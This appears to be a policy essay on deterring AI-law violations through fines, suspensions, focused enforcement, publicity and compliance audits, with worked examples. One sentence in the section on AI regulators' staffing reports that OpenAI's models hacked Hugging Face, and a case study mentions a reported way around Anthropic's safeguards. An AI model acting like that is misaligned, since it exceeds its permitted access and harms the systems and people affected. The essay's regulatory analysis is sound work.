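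The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The Court required the board to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to ban a film, and prove there that the film was unprotected. Any restraint before the court ruled had to be brief. For AI, a regulator might have 30 days to test a model against published criteria, after which the developer could release it unless the regulator had gone to court. This would also answer the practical complaint that, under licensing, an agency can block a release merely by doing nothing. The regulator would need enough staff to finish its tests in time, and a judge might need to see evidence too dangerous to publish.

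Partial enforceability could also create a legal problem. If a court accepts that weights are speech but sees the rule as aimed at what the weights do, it will usually ask whether the rule would directly and materially relieve a real harm. Opponents could object that a ban achieves nothing if anyone can still download the weights from a foreign site. The film industry faced that objection when it sued a magazine for posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld the order to take the program down even though it had already spread across the internet.

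## Choosing the sanctions

When a regulator catches a violator, it has to impose a penalty that makes the next violation less attractive. Legislators choose the penalty's size, its form, how soon it is imposed and whether it increases for repeat violations. AI laws tend to set only a maximum fine, which leaves most of the important choices unmade.

### How large the penalty should be

A maximum penalty of $1 million can be trivial or ruinous, depending on the developer's finances. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI, sorts developers into tiers partly by revenue, with thresholds at $50 million and $5 billion a year, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office. A company at the lower threshold takes in $1 million in about a week, and one at the upper threshold does so in less than two hours. A startup with $2 million in the bank would lose half its cash.

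The table compares four kinds of penalty. Each company gains a tenth of its yearly revenue by breaking a rule, and the regulator catches it after 120 days.

| Penalty | Lab with $5 billion in revenue and a $500 million gain | Startup with $5 million in revenue and a $500,000 gain |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap of $1 million | 0.2 percent of the gain | Twice the gain |
| 3 percent of yearly revenue | $150 million, or 30 percent of the gain | $150,000, or 30 percent of the gain |
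| $1 million a day | $120 million, or 24 percent of the gain | $120 million, or 24 years of revenue |
| Removal of the gain | $500 million | $500,000 |

With the fixed cap, a lab that was certain to get caught would still break the rule. A fine set as a share of revenue treats the two companies alike, but at 3 percent the fine alone is too low to deter either of them. If the regulator also takes away the gain from breaking the rule, the break-even detection probability falls to 77 percent. To bring it down to 25 percent, the fine would have to be 30 percent of revenue, which few legislators would vote for.

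Revenue can also be a poor basis for a penalty. Google took in more than $300 billion in 2023, so 3 percent would be over $9 billion even if the violation concerned one minor model. A new lab might have raised billions from investors but sold nothing, so 3 percent of its revenue would be zero. A legislature could fix the second problem by using the larger of two figures, such as a share of revenue and the cost of the developer's biggest training run.

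The FRONTIER Act would allow daily fines of up to $1 million per violation. A daily fine suits a missing safety report, because the developer can stop the fine by filing the report. But it is a poor fit for published weights, because the developer can't take them back, and a court would have to decide whether the violation lasted one day or continues indefinitely.

Taking away the gain from a violation adjusts the penalty to each company automatically, but someone has to estimate the gain. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) already does this for air pollution. Its fines have one part for the plant's economic benefit and another for the gravity of the violation, which depends on the harm, the toxicity of the pollutant and how long the release lasted (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018, *Escalation of Scrutiny*). An AI regulator could likewise add up the sales a lab made too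 early, and charge more if the model was especially dangerous or many people had access to it. The lab would argue that most of those customers would have come anyway. A law could presume that all sales during the violation count as gain unless the lab proves otherwise, since the lab has the sales records.

### When the violator cannot pay

A fine deters people only up to the amount they can pay, as with the chip trader who had $2 million in cash. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out that people who could not pay for the accidents they might cause take too little care, and also take up activities they would avoid if they had to pay for all the damage. His example of the second problem is a power company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

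Large AI developers can have the same problem. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophic risk begins at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A developer worth $300 million would lose the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $100 billion one.

One partial remedy is to excuse developers who took proper care. Suppose a $2 million precaution would cut the chance of a disaster from 10 to 5 percent, and the developer has $30 million to lose. If it must pay for any disaster it causes, the precaution saves it $1.5 million on average, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer skips it. If the law excuses developers who took the precaution, taking it saves the full $3 million in expected liability, so the developer takes it. Shavell found that this kind of rule, called negligence, gives people with limited assets a stronger incentive to take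 care than liability for every accident does. But courts must be able to determine what proper care was.

Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can tell how careful its customer is. The insurer then charges reckless developers more, and some will decide the activity isn't worth the premium. If the insurer can't tell, insurance makes things worse. In Shavell's model, injurers with full coverage and a fixed premium take no care, because they have nothing left at stake. An AI insurer could probably confirm that a lab had run a test, but it would struggle to judge whether the staff took the results seriously. It would also have very few past disasters to base a premium on.

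A bond removes the need to collect a fine, because the violator has already handed over the money. The chip trader with $2 million in cash and $10 million of goods at stake had a break-even detection probability of 29 percent. A $20 million bond would lower it to 14 percent, provided the money was the trader's own. An honest trader who could otherwise earn 10 percent on that money would lose $2 million a year. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that financial requirements may keep out people with few assets whose participation would have been worthwhile. The 1986 paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but on average causes only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who were willing to pay the $100,000.

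Prior approval can work regardless of the developer's wealth, because the developer has to take the safety measures before it starts. This is the strongest argument for licensing when the possible damage is larger than any company could pay for. But licensing is limited by the regulator's knowledge of which measures work, and a developer that has met every requirement still doesn't bear the cost of the remaining risk. A law can also make parent companies or major investors liable. Shavell thinks this helps if they have their own money at stake and can control what the developer does, which is more likely for a parent company than for a small shareholder.

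### Charging executives as well as companies

A fine on a company falls mainly on its shareholders. Suppose an executive owns 0.1 percent of a lab and will get a $10 million bonus for releasing a model early. Even if the lab is certain to be caught and fined $600 million, the executive's share of the loss is $600,000, so the executive still comes out ahead.

Personal penalties can correct this, but they can't replace penalties on companies. The law professors Jennifer Arlen and Reinier Kraakman argued in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997) that employees often have too little money for a personal fine to deter them, while the company can watch them, discipline them and change how it pays them. But a company that looks for wrongdoing may produce the evidence that convicts it, and if it pays the same penalty regardless, it may prefer not to look. Arlen and Kraakman therefore favoured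 lower penalties for companies that monitor their staff, report what they find and cooperate.

In some economic models, it doesn't matter how the law divides a fine between a company and its employees, because the company can raise the pay of anyone who takes a legal risk. A law can forbid companies from reimbursing or insuring executives for these fines, though it will be hard to tell a reimbursement from a generous bonus. Industry bans and prison sentences are harder to pass on to shareholders.

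Personal liability also assumes that the person knew about the risk and could have acted on it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that autonomous AI weakens both assumptions. British financial regulation holds senior managers responsible for their areas of the business, but if an AI agent breaks a rule in a way that nobody foresaw, it is hard to say which manager failed. Knowledge of the risk may also be split between companies. A developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use it, and the bank may never have heard of those weaknesses.

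The law should probably hold executives responsible for things that people still control, such as whether to run a required test, pay for monitoring, sign a truthful report and obey an order to stop. Prison makes sense for someone who lies about these things or deliberately defies an order, particularly if no fine they could pay would deter them. It makes much less sense for a manager whose AI system did something unexpected. Prosecutors would also have to prove the case beyond reasonable doubt, so a criminal penalty is usually less likely to be imposed than a civil one.

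### Keeping the worst violation the most expensive

If a law punishes a minor violation as harshly as a major one, someone who has already committed the minor violation has no legal reason to avoid the major one. Economists call the additional discouragement from a harsher penalty for the major violation marginal deterrence.

Suppose a treaty or law limits training compute and fines any developer caught exceeding the limit $100 million. The regulator finds half of all violations, so the expected fine is $50 million. That deters a slightly oversized run that would bring in $40 million, but not a run ten times over the limit that would bring in $90 million, so the more dangerous violation remains profitable. A developer that crosses the limit by accident also has no reason to stop, because continuing doesn't increase the fine.

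Raising the fine for the larger run to $250 million would solve the problem, as long as the developer could pay it. The gap between the two fines has to be larger if the worse violation is also easier to hide. If the regulator found only a fifth of the larger runs, the fine for them would have to exceed $450 million.

The FRONTIER Act grades its penalties. They are capped at $1 million a day for ordinary violations and $10 million a day for defying an emergency order, and wilful defiance is a crime. Within each grade, a regulator still has to keep fines for lesser violations below the maximum, because if it imposes the maximum for a late report, it can't threaten a heavier penalty for a false one.

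### Suspending a model quickly

A lab that expects to gain $500 million by selling an unapproved model for 120 days would earn about $4.2 million a day if sales are steady. If a regulator finds the violation but lets sales continue, it has to fine the lab more than $500 million to leave it worse off than if it had complied. If the regulator suspends the model after ten days, a fine of a little more than $42 million is enough. The suspension also protects the public during the other 110 days, which a later fine can't do.

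By the time a fine is imposed after four years of litigation, the executives who made the decision may also have left, and the model may have been off the market for years. Quick, mild penalties had impressive results in the Hawaiian probation experiment, but four other counties did not reproduce them, so speed alone isn't a reliable deterrent. The stronger argument for suspension is that it cuts short the gain and harm from the violation.

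The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 shows how fast a government can act. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and the company switched off both models within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). In the letter, the department required a licence for access by foreigners and imposed no fine. But it threatened criminal charges, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

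Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for these controls. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation, lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department can invoke the regulation by letter, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments.

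Both grounds were open to challenge. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had also said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein considered the framework at least plausible on its face. An official later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June the department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls entirely, with access returning the next day.

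The order got results within 18 days. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported way around its safeguards in over 99 percent of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company also promised the government earlier access to future models and computing power for its research. A lawsuit over a fine would have been very unlikely to produce any of this so quickly.

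Whether the order made anyone safer is less clear. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix a serious flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaw exposed nothing special, and that several weaker models, including some of its own, could find the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models, so outsiders could test them. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests. If Anthropic was right, the government took a product away from very many customers for little benefit.

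The case is also weak evidence about deterrence, because there was no published standard for Anthropic to break. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in statute. The directive may still have influenced other labs. On 26 June another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request. An executive order of 2 June had already created a voluntary process for such cooperation, so the developer might have done this without the directive.

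A suspension before any finding of guilt can cost an innocent company a great deal. For the lab earning $4.2 million a day, an 18-day suspension would cost $75 million. The power to suspend therefore needs limits that the June letter lacked. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Commerce Secretary would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and would bear the burden of justifying it at a quick hearing. The developer would also get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. These limits would barely slow the government in a real emergency.

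Regulators may also hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks rely on, and the threat of suspension will not deter a lab that expects them to hesitate. A narrower order is easier to carry out. The regulator could bar new customers, stop the lab from using the model internally, or switch off only the abilities that worry it.

### Penalties that grow with each violation

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, makes the best-known argument for starting gently. It pictures enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, the regulator persuades companies to comply, and most do. If a company doesn't, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then civil penalties, then criminal charges, and finally suspends or revokes the company's licence. Persuasion works partly because companies know the regulator can impose these harsher sanctions. Starting with the harshest would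 antagonise companies that had made honest mistakes, and they might then do no more than the law required.

US air-pollution enforcement has a similar structure. Most plants face routine inspections, but the EPA labels repeat or serious offenders "high priority violators", which brings more inspections and larger fines. Blundell and colleagues describe a Texas oil refinery that had committed only minor violations until 2011, when workers caused a leak by closing a valve that should have stayed open, and the refinery became a high priority violator. Its fine for another minor release in 2012 was double what it would otherwise have been. The higher fines continued until the refinery made two investments in pollution control, and it returned to ordinary status in 2013.

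The researchers used more than 2.3 million quarterly records of industrial plants to estimate how much of a burden each part of this system was to plants. On average, being a high priority violator was as burdensome as an extra fine of $10,900 a quarter, perhaps because it damaged a plant's reputation. Investing in pollution control was as costly as a fine of $480,000. Avoiding the status would take 11 years to justify that investment on its own, so most of the pressure has to come from the fines and inspections that go with it.

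They then simulated a system in which every violator paid the same fine regardless of its record. In the published version, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimate that pollution damage would rise by 164 percent if total fines stayed the same. To keep pollution at its existing level, the EPA would have to collect 519 percent more in fines. Escalation requires much less in fines because a plant can escape the higher ones by fixing the problem, and because the regulator doesn't waste large fines on plants that would have fixed it anyway. These results come from a model of how plants make decisions, and no one has tried the flat system on real plants. In the earlier version, they also found that making the fines escalate more steeply than they already did would change little.

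For AI, escalating sanctions suit frequent violations that do little harm, such as late incident reports, incomplete records or a host's failure to remove a named model. They are the wrong approach to a secret training run or the release of a very dangerous model, where the first violation may be the only one that matters. In those cases, a regulator should be able to go straight to suspension.

Escalation also depends on knowing who the violator is. A lab can't easily abandon its name, staff and data centres to get a clean record, but a chip reseller can close one company and open another within weeks. Regulators therefore have to link violations to a company's owners and directors.

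### How sanctions go wrong

In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $3, for parents who collected their children more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have begun to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the teachers.

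This study tested one tiny fine at six day-care centres, which is far too little to show that fines backfire in general, though people often cite it that way. Israeli drivers ran fewer red lights when the fine went up. A less psychological explanation for the day-care result is that parents had not known how the centres would react to lateness, then learned that the worst consequence was $3. That explanation applies quite well to AI companies. A lab that worries vaguely about what a regulator might do could find a $1 million cap reassuring. To prevent this, the law can state that paying the fine doesn't make the conduct lawful, and let the regulator suspend a company that keeps paying and continues the conduct.

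Penalties can also be so harsh that courts become reluctant to convict. If courts convict 60 percent of defendants when the penalty is $10 million, the average penalty is $6 million per defendant. If the legislature raises the penalty to $50 million and courts convict only 10 percent, the average falls to $5 million.

Larger penalties also make hiding more worthwhile. Suppose a lab can spend $5 million on concealment and cut its chance of detection from 40 to 20 percent. With a $20 million penalty, concealment would save it $4 million on average, so it doesn't hide. With a $100 million penalty, concealment would save it $20 million, so it does. The higher penalty still deters more, because violating now costs the lab $25 million on average instead of $8 million. But the regulator detects only 20 percent of the violations that still happen, instead of 40 percent, and for a dangerous model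 that could outweigh the added deterrence. Separate, heavier penalties for destroying records or lying to inspectors make concealment less attractive.

The same pressure can discourage people from reporting accidental violations. An engineer who accidentally gives a model too much access to the internet should tell someone at once, but may not if the mistake could end their career. American aviation has tried to address this problem since the 1970s. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days to a programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI regulator could offer similar protection for prompt reports of honest mistakes, and withhold it from anyone who acted deliberately or caused serious harm.

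The order to Anthropic may have discouraged reporting too. It followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing. If telling the government about a flaw can lead to a worldwide shutdown within days, a company that has invested in a lab has a reason not to report the next one. Clear standards for when a flaw justifies a suspension would reduce the fear of a shutdown.

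### Matching sanctions to actors

The right combination of sanctions depends on what each group can pay, what else it has to lose and how easily it can start again under another name.

| Actor | Ordinary violation | Serious or deliberate violation | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Removal of the gain plus a share of revenue, with a discount for prompt reporting | Immediate suspension of the model, loss of licence, and personal penalties for executives who lie or defy an order | A low fixed cap, which a lab can treat as a price |
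| Cloud companies and model hosts | An order to remove a model or cut off a customer, with a daily fine until the company obeys | Loss of government contracts or access to new chips | Penalties for failing at tasks they cannot carry out |
| Chip traders and other small firms | Seizure of the goods and forfeiture of a bond | A trading ban that covers the owners, and prison for deliberate smuggling | Fines far larger than the firm's assets |
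| Hobbyists | A warning, removal of any copies they share, or a small and quick fine | Prosecution for the harm itself, or for tools made specifically to cause it | Ruinous fines and long sentences that courts will not impose |

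## Spending a small enforcement budget and making the risk known

Even a well-chosen sanction deters few people if the regulator can rarely impose it. Suppose 100 firms are openly breaking a rule, and the regulator has enough lawyers to punish ten of them a year. Each firm would comply if its chance of punishment were above 40 percent. If the regulator picks its ten cases at random, each firm faces only a 10 percent risk, so all 100 keep breaking the rule.

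The regulator could instead name 20 firms and announce that it will use all ten sanctions on them. Each firm would face a 50 percent risk of punishment even if all 20 kept violating, so they comply. The regulator still has its ten sanctions and can aim them at another 20 firms the next year. The first 20 stay at the top of the list, so any that violate again will be punished first. After five years all 100 firms comply, without the regulator hiring more staff.

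### Why concentration can work

The policy scholar Mark Kleiman called this approach "dynamic concentration". Kleiman (2009), in *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, illustrates it with two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, and the penalty for breaking it is $15, but the enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each has a 50% chance of being punished. The average penalty is then $7.50, less than the $10 cost of complying, so both violate. If the enforcer announces that it will punish Al first if he violates, Al complies. Bob would then be the only violator and certain to be punished, so he complies too, and the enforcer punishes nobody.

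The same people can therefore settle into either good or bad behaviour. In the example with 100 firms, ten sanctions are enough as long as fewer than 25 firms violate, because each violator then faces a more than 40 percent chance of punishment. A temporary increase in staff could also work. If the regulator could punish 41 firms for a single year, all 100 would comply, and ten sanctions would then be enough to keep them complying.

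In *The Advantage of Focusing Law Enforcement Effort*, Lando and Shavell (2002) reach a similar conclusion about tax audits. In their example, a false deduction is worth $100, the penalty is $1,000, and the tax authority can audit 6 percent of returns. The expected penalty is $60, so everyone cheats. If the authority announces that it will audit only people whose names begin with A to M, their risk of an audit doubles to 12 percent. Their expected penalty rises to $120, so they stop cheating. The people from N to Z were already cheating, so ending their audits doesn't increase cheating.

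But the tax authority can never move on to the second half of the alphabet. An auditor has to check an honest return to learn that it is honest, so compliance doesn't free up any audits. Kleiman's method needs violations the regulator can see without an inspection, such as a host offering a banned model or a developer failing to publish its safety plan. For hidden violations, such as false incident reports, ten inspections a year can hold at most 24 firms above the 40 percent mark, however many years the regulator waits.

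Lando and Shavell show that spreading enforcement evenly can be better than concentrating it when most potential violators have little to gain, since even a small risk then deters many of them. They also find no advantage in concentrating if each additional inspector costs the same, because a level of enforcement worth paying for in one place is then worth paying for everywhere.

### When concentration fails

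The firms last in the queue know they are safe from enforcement for four years. That may be tolerable for late paperwork, but a developer can publish dangerous weights in a day. The regulator should therefore order its list by harm. Lemos and Stein (2010) propose targeting the worst violations first. Violators would then switch to milder ones to avoid standing out, and the regulator could target those next.

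Firms may also move out of the target group. Lando and Shavell point out that drivers can switch to a road without police, while taxpayers are unlikely to change their names to avoid an audit. Frontier labs, like taxpayers, are unlikely to leave the target group, but the owners of a small chip reseller can open a new company that isn't on the list.

The 100-firm example also assumes that every firm responds to the threat. If one in five would violate regardless, the regulator would use up its ten sanctions on those firms each year before reaching the 50th firm on the list. It can cover all 100 firms only if fewer than one in ten would violate regardless.

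The firms at the top of the list will also complain, with some justification, that their competitors are getting away with the same conduct. A regulator should therefore choose firms by a published criterion, such as size or the number of people exposed to the violation. This also makes it harder for officials to single out companies they dislike.

### Evidence from gangs and crackdowns

Police in many American cities have tried a similar approach called focused deterrence. They meet members of violent gangs, warn them that further violence will bring police attention to the whole group, and offer help with jobs, housing or addiction. *Focused deterrence strategies effects on crime* (Braga, Weisburd and Turchan, 2019) reviewed 24 evaluations, 19 of which reported a noteworthy fall in crime. In Boston in the 1990s, youth homicides fell by 63 percent.

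None of the 24 evaluations was a randomized trial, and those with stronger designs found smaller effects. Cities tend to start these programmes when violence is unusually high, so violence might have fallen anyway. When Boston revived its programme in the 2000s, researchers compared the targeted gangs with similar gangs elsewhere in the city and still found a large effect, a 31 percent reduction in shootings. Four of the nine programmes aimed at drug markets had no significant effect. In Kansas City, homicides were down 40 percent after one month, but the reduction had shrunk to 29 percent after six months and was no longer significant after a year.

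The evidence on displacement is encouraging but limited. Only five of the evaluations looked for it, and none found a significant increase in crime nearby. In Boston, shootings also fell by 24 percent among untargeted gangs that were allies or rivals of the targeted ones.

Better evidence is coming from England, where a trial in five cities randomly assigned 2,976 people to focused deterrence or a control group. According to Youth Endowment Fund's *Focused Deterrence*, the programme ended in March 2026 and the final report is due in late 2027. Staff have already found it hard to convey a threat of punishment when the courts are so slow. Kleiman's examples of success were the Hawaiian probation programme, whose results four other counties failed to reproduce, and a drug-market programme in High Point, North Carolina, where violent crime fell by 14 percent.

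A crackdown concentrates enforcement in a short period, and it is especially efficient if people keep complying after the police leave. A guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that this sometimes happens. But *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (2012), a study of foot patrols in violent areas of Philadelphia, found no benefit after the patrols ended. It also found that the effect faded during 22-week patrols but not during 12-week ones. An AI regulator could reasonably prefer several short campaigns to one long one, but it shouldn't count on the effect continuing after its inspectors leave.

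### Publicising real cases

Publicity can make one case deter many firms. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects less than 1 percent of American workplaces a year, began issuing press releases whenever a penalty exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. Workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff are similar, so comparing what happened around each group isolates the effect of the publicity. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that other workplaces improved their compliance and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

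The exact number is less certain than the general result. Johnson's 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more inspections, and found 73 percent fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. It found an improvement only where unions were strong, which suggests that employers feared their workers' reaction more than OSHA's. The American Economic Association notes that weaker unions and struggling local newspapers may reduce the effect.

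Publicity might work well on AI labs because, although they have few unions, their engineers can easily find other jobs and their large customers read the news. It would probably have less effect on a chip reseller with six employees and customers who don't want to know where the chips came from.

Fining one company also influences others. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied water pollution from 217 American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. One additional fine reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds over the following year, and the other mills responded almost as strongly as the one that paid. An additional inspection had a much smaller effect. The mills reported their own pollution, so dishonest reporting could explain some of the improvement, although Shimshack and Ward found no sign of it.

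Formal notices and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on the mills, so warnings alone may not be enough. They can still save money when backed by a penalty. Nyborg and Telle (2003), in *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, show in theory how a regulator with limited capacity can keep control by warning violators first and dropping the case if they stop. The regulator then only has to send most violators a letter and can save its prosecutions for the rest. Letters can also be sent before any violation. Blais and Bacher found that a written reminder of the penalties for insurance fraud changed policyholders' behaviour, according to *Insurance Fraud in Korea, Its Seriousness, and Policy Implications*.

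An AI regulator could write to every registered chip exporter with a short account of its latest case, including the penalty and how long the investigation took. It could also tell exporters how many inspections it plans for the coming year without revealing where. These letters would cost very little and would be honest as long as the regulator carried out the inspections. They would help most where exporters underestimate the risk of being caught. If exporters already overestimate it, publishing the true detection rate could make violations more common, so a regulator may reasonably publicise its cases without volunteering that rate.

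### Empty threats

Exaggerating the risk of punishment works at first, as it did with Britain's drink-driving law and Sweden's file-sharing law, but the effect fades once people learn the real risk. Suppose the regulator in the first example promises to punish half of its 20 named firms and then manages only two cases. The firms learn that the real risk was 10 percent, and the next 20 will ignore its announcement. The regulator would have done better to name four firms and punish any that broke the rules.

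Losing in court can have the same effect. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, but *Top 10 enforcement patterns in AI regulation (July 2026 update)* (Sun, 2026) reports that a court annulled the fine in March 2026 because the authority lacked jurisdiction. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, also concluded that its powers did not cover xAI's Grok chatbot when people used it to make sexual deepfakes. A new regulator should start with a case it is very likely to win, even if another company has done something worse, unless the worse violation is too dangerous to leave until later.

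When a threat works so well that the regulator never has to punish anyone, the regulator looks idle to legislators. If they cut its capacity from ten sanctions a year to four, the 100 firms might keep complying for a while. But only ten firms, instead of 25, would now have to violate together to lower each violator's risk of being sanctioned to 40 percent, and other firms would then have reason to join them.

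### What AI regulators can afford

The European Union's AI Office gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that this unit and the regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027.

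These numbers are small for the work. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* counts well over 100 responsibilities for the office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. It adds that very few outside evaluators are qualified to help. The office has also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, Brando Benifei, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog."

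But the office has few companies to watch. About a dozen developers worldwide had probably trained a model above the EU's threshold by mid-2025, so 36 people is roughly three per developer. Since any of the dozen could cause a disaster, it would make little sense to ignore nine of them. The office could instead concentrate on one kind of violation at a time and tell every developer which one. Unreported incidents would be a good place to start. The office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in their labs as the first test of the rules. The office can also interview a company's staff, and it has opened a confidential channel for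 whistleblowers, according to McNeil's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

The US Commerce Department has a harder job with chips, because it has to watch many small traders. Federal prosecutors have brought about two smuggling cases a year since 2025. If a trader's break-even point is 14 percent, two cases a year can deter at most 14 traders, even if investigators can find every violation among them. Governments have already concentrated on a few places. Sun describes arrests in Singapore and tighter rules in Malaysia, two countries that smugglers have used as routes to China. That is sensible, but a trader can ship through another country, so the department also needs to watch for new routes.

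The department would also administer the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026. The bill would give nearly all the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have to write rules for safety frameworks, license outside evaluators, review incident reports and advise on emergency orders. The main regulations would be due within 180 days. Yet the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions, authorises no budget or special hiring powers, and gives the office very little ability to charge fees. An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts more than its normal salaries.

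Critics of the bill are right that this is a serious weakness. Congress could still fund the office through its ordinary budget, but a new office would probably spend most of the first 180 days hiring. The Commerce Department already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation that tests models, and the bill doesn't mention it. A maximum fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order won't deter labs much if nobody at the department can tell when an order is needed.

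State attorneys general know how to investigate and sue large companies. California's opened an investigation into xAI in January 2026 after Grok produced sexual deepfakes. Those images were publicly visible, but discovering that a lab had left an incident out of its reports would take engineers who can read the lab's internal records, and a state would struggle to match what the labs pay them. California, New York and Illinois have similar enough laws that they could share one technical team, which would also spare the labs from answering the same questions three times.

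### How to tell whether a rule is working

A regulator may find fewer violations than it did last year because fewer occurred or because each one was less likely to be detected. The number of detected cases is the number of violations multiplied by the chance of detecting each one, so a fall in detected cases is not enough to show success.

| Situation | Violations | Chance of detection | Detected cases |
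|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 | 20 percent | 40 |
| This year, if the rule is deterring firms | 100 | 20 percent | 20 |
| This year, if inspectors have become less effective | 200 | 10 percent | 20 |
| This year, if violations are more common and better hidden | 400 | 5 percent | 20 |

*Restrictive Deterrence in Drug Offenses* distinguishes people who give up an offence entirely from those who only cut back or change how they commit it to lower their risk. Criminologists call the second response restrictive deterrence, and it can make a failing rule look successful.

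Random audits can help separate these explanations because they don't depend on tips or suspicion. Suppose a regulator thoroughly inspects 50 randomly chosen chip resellers out of 500 and finds violations at five. Its best estimate is that 10 percent of all resellers are in violation, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 22 percent. If the inspections miss half of all violations, the estimate doubles. Even if most inspections follow leads, the regulator needs some random ones every year to track the violation rate over time.

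With only eight labs, randomly sampling companies would be useless, so an auditor should sample each lab's records instead. If the auditor checks 300 randomly chosen internal incident records and finds that the lab handled all of them properly, the auditor can be about 95 percent confident that the lab mishandled no more than 1 percent of its recorded incidents. This works only if the lab hasn't kept the worst incidents out of its records.

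Shimshack and Ward could not secretly test the mills' water, so they also checked whether mills reported more pollution when an inspector was present, which would have suggested that they under-reported the rest of the time. The difference was small and could have been chance. An AI regulator could likewise compare a lab's incident reports from months with and without a resident evaluator. If reported incidents jumped whenever the evaluator was present, the regulator would have good reason to distrust the reports from other months.

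Surveys can show whether firms expect to be caught. *Red light camera interventions for reducing traffic violations and traffic crashes* describes a survey in which 61 percent of people in cities with red-light cameras thought a driver who ran a red light was likely to get a ticket, compared with 46 percent in cities without them. The cities may have differed in other ways, so a regulator would learn more by asking the same group before and after a change in enforcement. For example, a university could run an anonymous survey for the regulator, asking chip traders how many of 100 illegal shipments the authorities would find within a year. If the typical answer is five and traders would break even at a 14 percent chance of detection, the rule probably isn't deterring them, whatever the actual detection rate is.

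The regulator also has to look for violations outside the group it is targeting. If chip seizures fall in Singapore while server exports rise sharply from a country that barely traded in them before, the smuggling has probably moved. A rise in the price of smuggled chips from 1.5 times the manufacturer's price to double suggests that smuggling has become harder or riskier, unless demand in China has risen too. For a ban on hosting a model, the regulator could compare the fall in use at American hosts with any rise at foreign ones. If American use falls by a million requests a day and foreign use rises by 900,000, the ban has mostly sent users abroad.

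## Testing current AI laws and bills

Five questions are enough to test most AI laws: who has to obey, what the law forbids, how anyone would discover a violation, what the violator would lose, and how likely detection would have to be for that loss to deter. The last answer depends on the violator, so a fair comparison of laws has to assume the same violator for each.

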